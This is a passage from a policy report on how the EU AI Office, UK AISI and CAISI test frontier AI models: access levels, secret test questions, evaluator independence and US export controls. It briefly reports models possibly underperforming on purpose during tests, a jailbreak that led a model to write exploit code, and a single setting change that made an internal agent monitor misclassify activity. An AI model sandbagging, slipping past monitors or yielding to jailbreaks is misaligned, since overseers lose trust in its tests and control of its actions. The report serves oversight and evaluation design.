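- SecureBio may withhold dangerous information and protected intellectual property.
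- The developer sees the report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal.
- The developer has no authority to remove a result because it is unfavourable.
- If SecureBio removes anything, it indicates whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

To decide whether question 57 is dangerous, SecureBio would check it against a reference set of biology requests that models should refuse, or consult academics, civil society and governments. It would not give the developer the answer. Readers would still learn the score, the tools and settings, which model versions SecureBio tested, and how long it had access to them.

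The Code would be stronger if it adopted the last of these rules for public summaries. Measure 10.2 lets a company remove sensitive material but doesn't require it to state whether the removals affect the conclusions. Such a statement would warn readers when something important was missing, without revealing any secrets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same rule for evaluators who work inside a company.

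### Openness, security and a fair defence

The scientific case for publishing methods and results is strong, but it is weaker for publishing the questions. A second laboratory needs a good description of the method to build its own version of a test, but not the original questions. Publishing the questions also doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the mistakes in them, as the wrong file name in Intercode showed.

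A company facing a fine has a stronger claim to see the test questions than a researcher does, because it has to respond to the score it received. Showing them only to named outside experts is a reasonable compromise, but the company must then find experts who are qualified, independent and available at short notice.

A neutral panel could help when the two sides' experts disagree. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on private bodies that would check AI tools, proposes that evaluators who took no part in the original test should review disputed findings. The panel would see only the parts of the record relevant to the dispute. The company, the oversight body and, where necessary, a court or regulator would receive the full report, and the public would get a statement of the test's scope, result and limitations.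 The paper also notes that there are few qualified evaluators and many of them work for AI companies, so a neutral panel may be hard to assemble.

Technology can keep questions secret during a test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both the evaluator and the developer need privacy, and explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to provide it. MINT Research describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A system like this would let the company's outside experts repeat the AI Office's test without revealing question 57 to the company. But a virologist would still have to read the question to check whether the official answer was right.

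The office could also keep its most valuable questions out of its case. It could use a secret set to decide which companies to investigate, then test a company's model again with a second set that it was willing to disclose to the defence. If the model scored about 70% on both sets, the Commission could rely on the second score and keep the first set for later tests. The office would have to write more questions and retire those it had used in a case. Dangerous questions would still have to stay with the outside experts.

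A mock case would show how much access a fair defence needs. The organisers would plant ten errors in an answer key and give several teams of experts 21 days to challenge the result. Some teams would see redacted documents, some a sample of the questions, and others all the questions. If the teams with redacted documents found nearly all the errors that mattered, the Commission could safely disclose less. If only the teams with all the questions found them, withholding questions would seriously weaken a company's defence.

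A second experiment could measure leakage. The AI Office would divide 800 harmless questions at random into two halves, disclose one half to outside experts under the usual terms, and test new models on both halves a year later. If a model scored 80% on the disclosed half and 70% on the other, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points. Such a gap would suggest that the terms of disclosure were failing. The EU's courts will need to rule on whether questions that the office wrote itself count as evidence or as internal documents.

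## Do legal powers and consequences make the testing better or worse?

The European Commission can order a company to provide a version of its model with fewer safeguards, while UK AISI would have to ask for one. This access matters because the public version may refuse to answer test questions. If the AI Office wrote 200 excellent virology questions and the public version refused half of them, the office would learn little from testing that version alone.

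A company can refuse a research institute's request, delay it until after release, or allow only a few days' access when the testers wanted weeks. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Testers who will need the company's cooperation again also have a reason to soften their reports.

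The argument against legal powers is that people become guarded when a test can lead to penalties. An engineer might mention to a visiting researcher that the company's monitoring system misses some attacks. If that remark could contribute to a fine of 3% of turnover, the company's lawyers would probably tell staff to answer only written questions. Testers might also prefer familiar methods that are easy to defend in court.

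Legal powers and consequences can make testing better in some ways and worse in others at the same time. A legal order can give testers access to a company's servers, but it can't make the staff volunteer what they know.

### What the Commission can demand

Article 2 of the European Commission's implementing regulation describes the access that the Commission can order for an Article 92 evaluation. It must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and it can include everything that the provider's own employees have. The article specifically mentions

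- the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training
- source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers are using it.

The provider must remove any technical or other constraint that materially impedes the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum speeds and capacities, so a provider can't comply by offering a connection so slow that ten runs take months. It can have logging switched off, but only as far as is necessary to protect the test.

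The procedure is less flexible than a research agreement because the Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the means, components and conditions of access, and the deadline for providing it. Suppose the decision only allows testers to question the model and read its answers, and they later suspect that it is underperforming on purpose. The Commission would probably need a new decision before they could investigate by examining the model's internal calculations. UK AISI could ask the company for that access, though the company could refuse.

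### How much access the institutes get by agreement

The Code requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels, each of which includes the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time |
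|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask questions and read the answers and written reasoning, with safeguards on or off | Outline of the training data, instructions, tools and safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | Retrain the model on the testers' data, and see the probabilities it gives to possible words | Detailed description of the company's own evaluations | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | See and change the model's internal calculations | Full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

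In their reading of the Code, Level 1 corresponds to best practice, Level 2 to the state of the art, and Level 3 to something more innovative.

Deeper access can make a result more precise. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of choosing the right answer to each of the 200 virology questions. If testers ask each question once, chance alone gives the score a standard error of 3.2 points. With Level 2 access, they can read the 70% directly from the model's probabilities. This works best when the model answers without writing out its reasoning first, because its choice may otherwise depend on the reasoning it happens to write.

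Level 3 access can reveal things that no set of questions would. In studies of open models, researchers found harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging by examining or altering a model's internal workings. Level 3 access is also the riskiest for the company, because someone who has it could reconstruct parts of the model.

UK AISI and CAISI have had some Level 2 access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. The companies also supplied details of the classifiers' design, known weaknesses and scores. But UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, much less than the 20 business days in Level 1. Charnock and colleagues found no external evaluator with Level 3 access to a closed model, though they relied on public information and could have missed confidential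 arrangements.

The Commission can therefore demand more than either institute is publicly known to have received. Even Level 3 doesn't include a copy of the weights. The institutes have the advantage of often testing before release, when a warning can still affect the launch. The Commission, by contrast, will usually have to ask for documents first.

### Who may test for the Commission

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, and Article 3 sets out how it should judge their independence. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also check at least the previous 12 months for contracts between the expert and any provider, including competitors of the company under test. It must consider the expert's previous work for the Commission too, presumably because an expert who relies on such appointments might want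 to please the regulator.

The experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. The company can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the requirements.

Under Article 4, the Commission can find experts by publishing a call for applications, keeping a standing list of those it selects, using the EU's normal procurement procedure, or directly appointing members of the Scientific Panel.

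These rules could exclude many of the best candidates, because evaluators gain experience of advanced models by working with the companies that make them. METR, for example, examined systems at both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. If the Commission wanted METR to test an OpenAI model in February 2027, the regulation would require it to consider both engagements, though neither would automatically disqualify METR. If the Commission were too strict, it might find only experts who had never tested an advanced model.

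The AI Office is also working on standards for the evaluators that companies hire. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* introduces a report, published on 21 October 2026, on a workshop held in July. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the office's proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. They were generally positive but asked for clarification, including on how to score financial and management independence. The office says its views may change as the field develops.

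The Code lets a company do without an evaluator if it can't find a qualified one, and public scores would help the office check such a claim. But evaluators whose income depended on a good score might choose methods the office already liked over the experiments that improve testing.

### Can the AI Office use its powers?

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit, probably the same as its AI safety unit, had 36 staff in July 2026. In late September, the New York Times reported that the office was still building the technical knowledge it needed, according to Uuk's summary of the article. The think tank Pour Demain recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. UK AISI, which has no laws to enforce, already has more than 100 technical staff.

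By a rough calculation, the unit's 36 employees could test about eight models a year if they spent a quarter of their time on testing. This assumes that testing one model for the Code's four main risks takes three people per risk for 20 business days, or 240 working days in total. If each employee works 220 days a year, the unit has 7,920 working days, enough for 33 such tests, but its staff also have to read Model Reports, question companies and prepare cases. Eight tests a year would be enough for spot checks, but not for checking every important release.

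A legal power can also influence companies before anyone uses it. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened cases against X, TikTok and others soon after that law's main duties took effect. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms began to take the law more seriously. The comparison is limited because the team behind those cases was larger and could draw on years of experience in competition law.

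Political caution could matter as much as staffing. According to Uuk's summary of the New York Times article, the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to step up regulation, because Europe might suffer economically and geopolitically if other countries didn't follow. If so, the office might hesitate to order a test even if it had enough testers and a strong legal case.

### Evaluators inside the company

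In an embedded evaluation, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. The AI Office will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. It wants advice on who should qualify as an evaluator, how long evaluators should stay, what they may publish, and how to settle disputes when they want to widen their investigation. One question is whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade the evaluators.

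The Commission's invitation refers to proposals from three organisations. The AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum conditions for such work, and Apollo Research a set of principles. GovAI's paper, by Charnock and colleagues, describes the experience so far.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the company was much less likely to monitor it. METR said this weakness would have been very hard to find without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

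METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but got less of what they needed. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. The investigators had no legal powers. An Article 2 order could have covered both kinds of access if the Act applied to the incident.

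The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. The GovAI paper recommends continuous assessments that cover at least how internal agents are monitored and restricted, and whether models behave as intended. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months.

The paper also explains how legal consequences could discourage such arrangements. Evaluators may hold records that a court can demand, just as an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that volunteers for an assessment therefore takes on a legal risk that its more secretive rivals avoid. If the law required every major developer to host evaluators, those rivals would lose this advantage, but staff might still be less open with the evaluators.

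GovAI's proposed reporting procedure might preserve some of that openness. Evaluators would take problems to a senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board or another oversight body if the company didn't resolve them. A government body would hear only about particularly serious problems left unresolved after these steps. This might reassure an engineer who wanted to report a minor flaw, but it would leave the AI Office unaware of many problems that could help it assess compliance.

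### How American testing acquired legal force

In June 2026, the US government showed that it did not need a law like the AI Act to impose serious consequences when it had concerns about a model. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. Companies would give the government access up to 30 days before wider release. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft had set 90 days. The order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

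The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models the framework covers. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is one of the bodies consulted on the process and threshold, according to IAPS. NIST also helped write the framework, alongside the Treasury, the NSA and others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

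The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) soon questioned how voluntary the arrangement would be. It asked whether the government might use early access to impose "soft mandates" or obtain concessions.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations. On 12 June, the Commerce Department limited access to both models using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to provide the models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

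Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the test on other models. Weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code.

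If Anthropic's tests were sound, the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't already get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that the company considered the version without safeguards too dangerous for general release. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore have justified government action even if this one did not.

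The government and Anthropic had no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that only reproduced what weaker models could do would score low on the first criterion. The scale would give governments a clearer basis for action, but a company that helps to write it could gain from setting the threshold for a serious jailbreak too high.

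Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the department's letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity.

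OpenAI was affected too. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of trusted partners. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, Axios reported. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can't treat a government request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank strongly criticises the administration but accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that Congress never authorised such a system and that the rules are secret.

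The government finished the framework in early August without publishing it. Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's analysis, says in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, that this left it unclear which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments. The second uncertainty matters to UK AISI and the AI Office because one government's legal powers could stop another government's testing. On Mayer Brown's description, the June controls would have required a licence before Anthropic could give either body access to the two models.

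### What part did CAISI play?

There is no public evidence that a CAISI evaluation led to the restrictions on Anthropic or the limited release of GPT-5.6. The Amazon report prompted the action against Anthropic. OpenAI said it limited its release because of a government request and did not mention any test result.

CAISI had a role in resolving the dispute. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. This may have helped persuade the government, but the official reason for lifting the controls came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles exports. The bureau had assessed the risk of the models reaching the wrong people, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Nobody has said publicly how far that assessment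 relied on CAISI's tests.

CAISI's publications did change, or at least came under pressure. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reports. The reported instruction came within days of the executive order and before the export controls, so the controls can't have caused it. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the administration to let CAISI resume publishing (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

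CAISI published its studies of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and NIST later added a notice about GLM-5.3, so any ban was either temporary or didn't apply to Chinese models. In August, Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress, cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on content manipulation in its latest evaluations of Chinese models (Khanna (2026)). Even if those reports are right, CAISI may still be testing for manipulation.

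CAISI's published methods show no clear change after June. Its July studies still used public and private benchmarks and stated their limitations. CAISI keeps its methods for testing unreleased American models largely secret, so a change there could easily have gone unnoticed.

The centre's independence was already in doubt. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the centre's previous director, a former Anthropic employee, had been pushed out after four days. A tester that is independent of the companies it tests may still not be independent of its government.

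### Cooperation under pressure

The American events count against the simple claim that companies stop cooperating when tests have consequences. After the controls, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, a team of its own staff for joint work, and computing power for government tests. But some of this extended nearly two years of earlier cooperation, and a company that wants its product back on sale has little choice but to cooperate. The promises cover only what Anthropic agreed to hand over, so they don't show whether its engineers became more or less willing to mention problems that nobody had asked about.

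These events also don't show how the EU's powers will work. A company under investigation by the Commission can read the rules, receive reasons for an access order and challenge a fine in court. Anthropic faced an unpublished government order that took effect immediately, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Companies might be guarded in both cases, but cooperating with a tester is much easier when the consequences are predictable.

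The evidence is better on access than on openness. Under voluntary agreements, testers have received unreleased models and some Level 2 access, but have had to meet very short deadlines. Legal powers could secure fuller access and more time if the AI Office had enough skilled people to use them. Until the office completes an Article 92 evaluation, nobody can tell whether testers with employee-level access would find dangers that UK AISI would have missed.

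The three bodies could provide some of the missing evidence by publishing, for each evaluation, the level of access, how many days it lasted and any requests the company refused. They wouldn't have to name the model or reveal its scores. If UK AISI's access became shorter or shallower after the Commission's powers began in August 2026, that would suggest companies were becoming more guarded, although there could be other causes.

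An experiment could measure whether employees are less open with evaluators when the AI Office might see what they say. A company would choose ten weaknesses in its monitoring that its staff already knew about, and two teams of evaluators would interview randomly chosen employees. The company would tell the employees that one team's notes could go to the AI Office and that the other's would stay confidential. If the confidential team heard about nine weaknesses and the other about four, the AI Office would have good reason to keep some research interviews separate from enforcement.

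### Will Britain give UK AISI legal powers?

In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said that a future AI bill would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the country's AI institute into an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the government has given the institute such powers.

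Parliament could give UK AISI a right to test models without letting it punish companies for the results. The institute would no longer have to accept less than a week for an important test, and a company would risk a penalty only for refusing access. A separate regulator, like the one the Ada Lovelace Institute wants, could decide what to do about dangerous models. Companies would want to know when UK AISI had to pass its findings to that regulator, because their lawyers would treat the institute as part of the regulator if it had to pass on everything. But its warnings would have no more force than they have now if it never passed on any findings.
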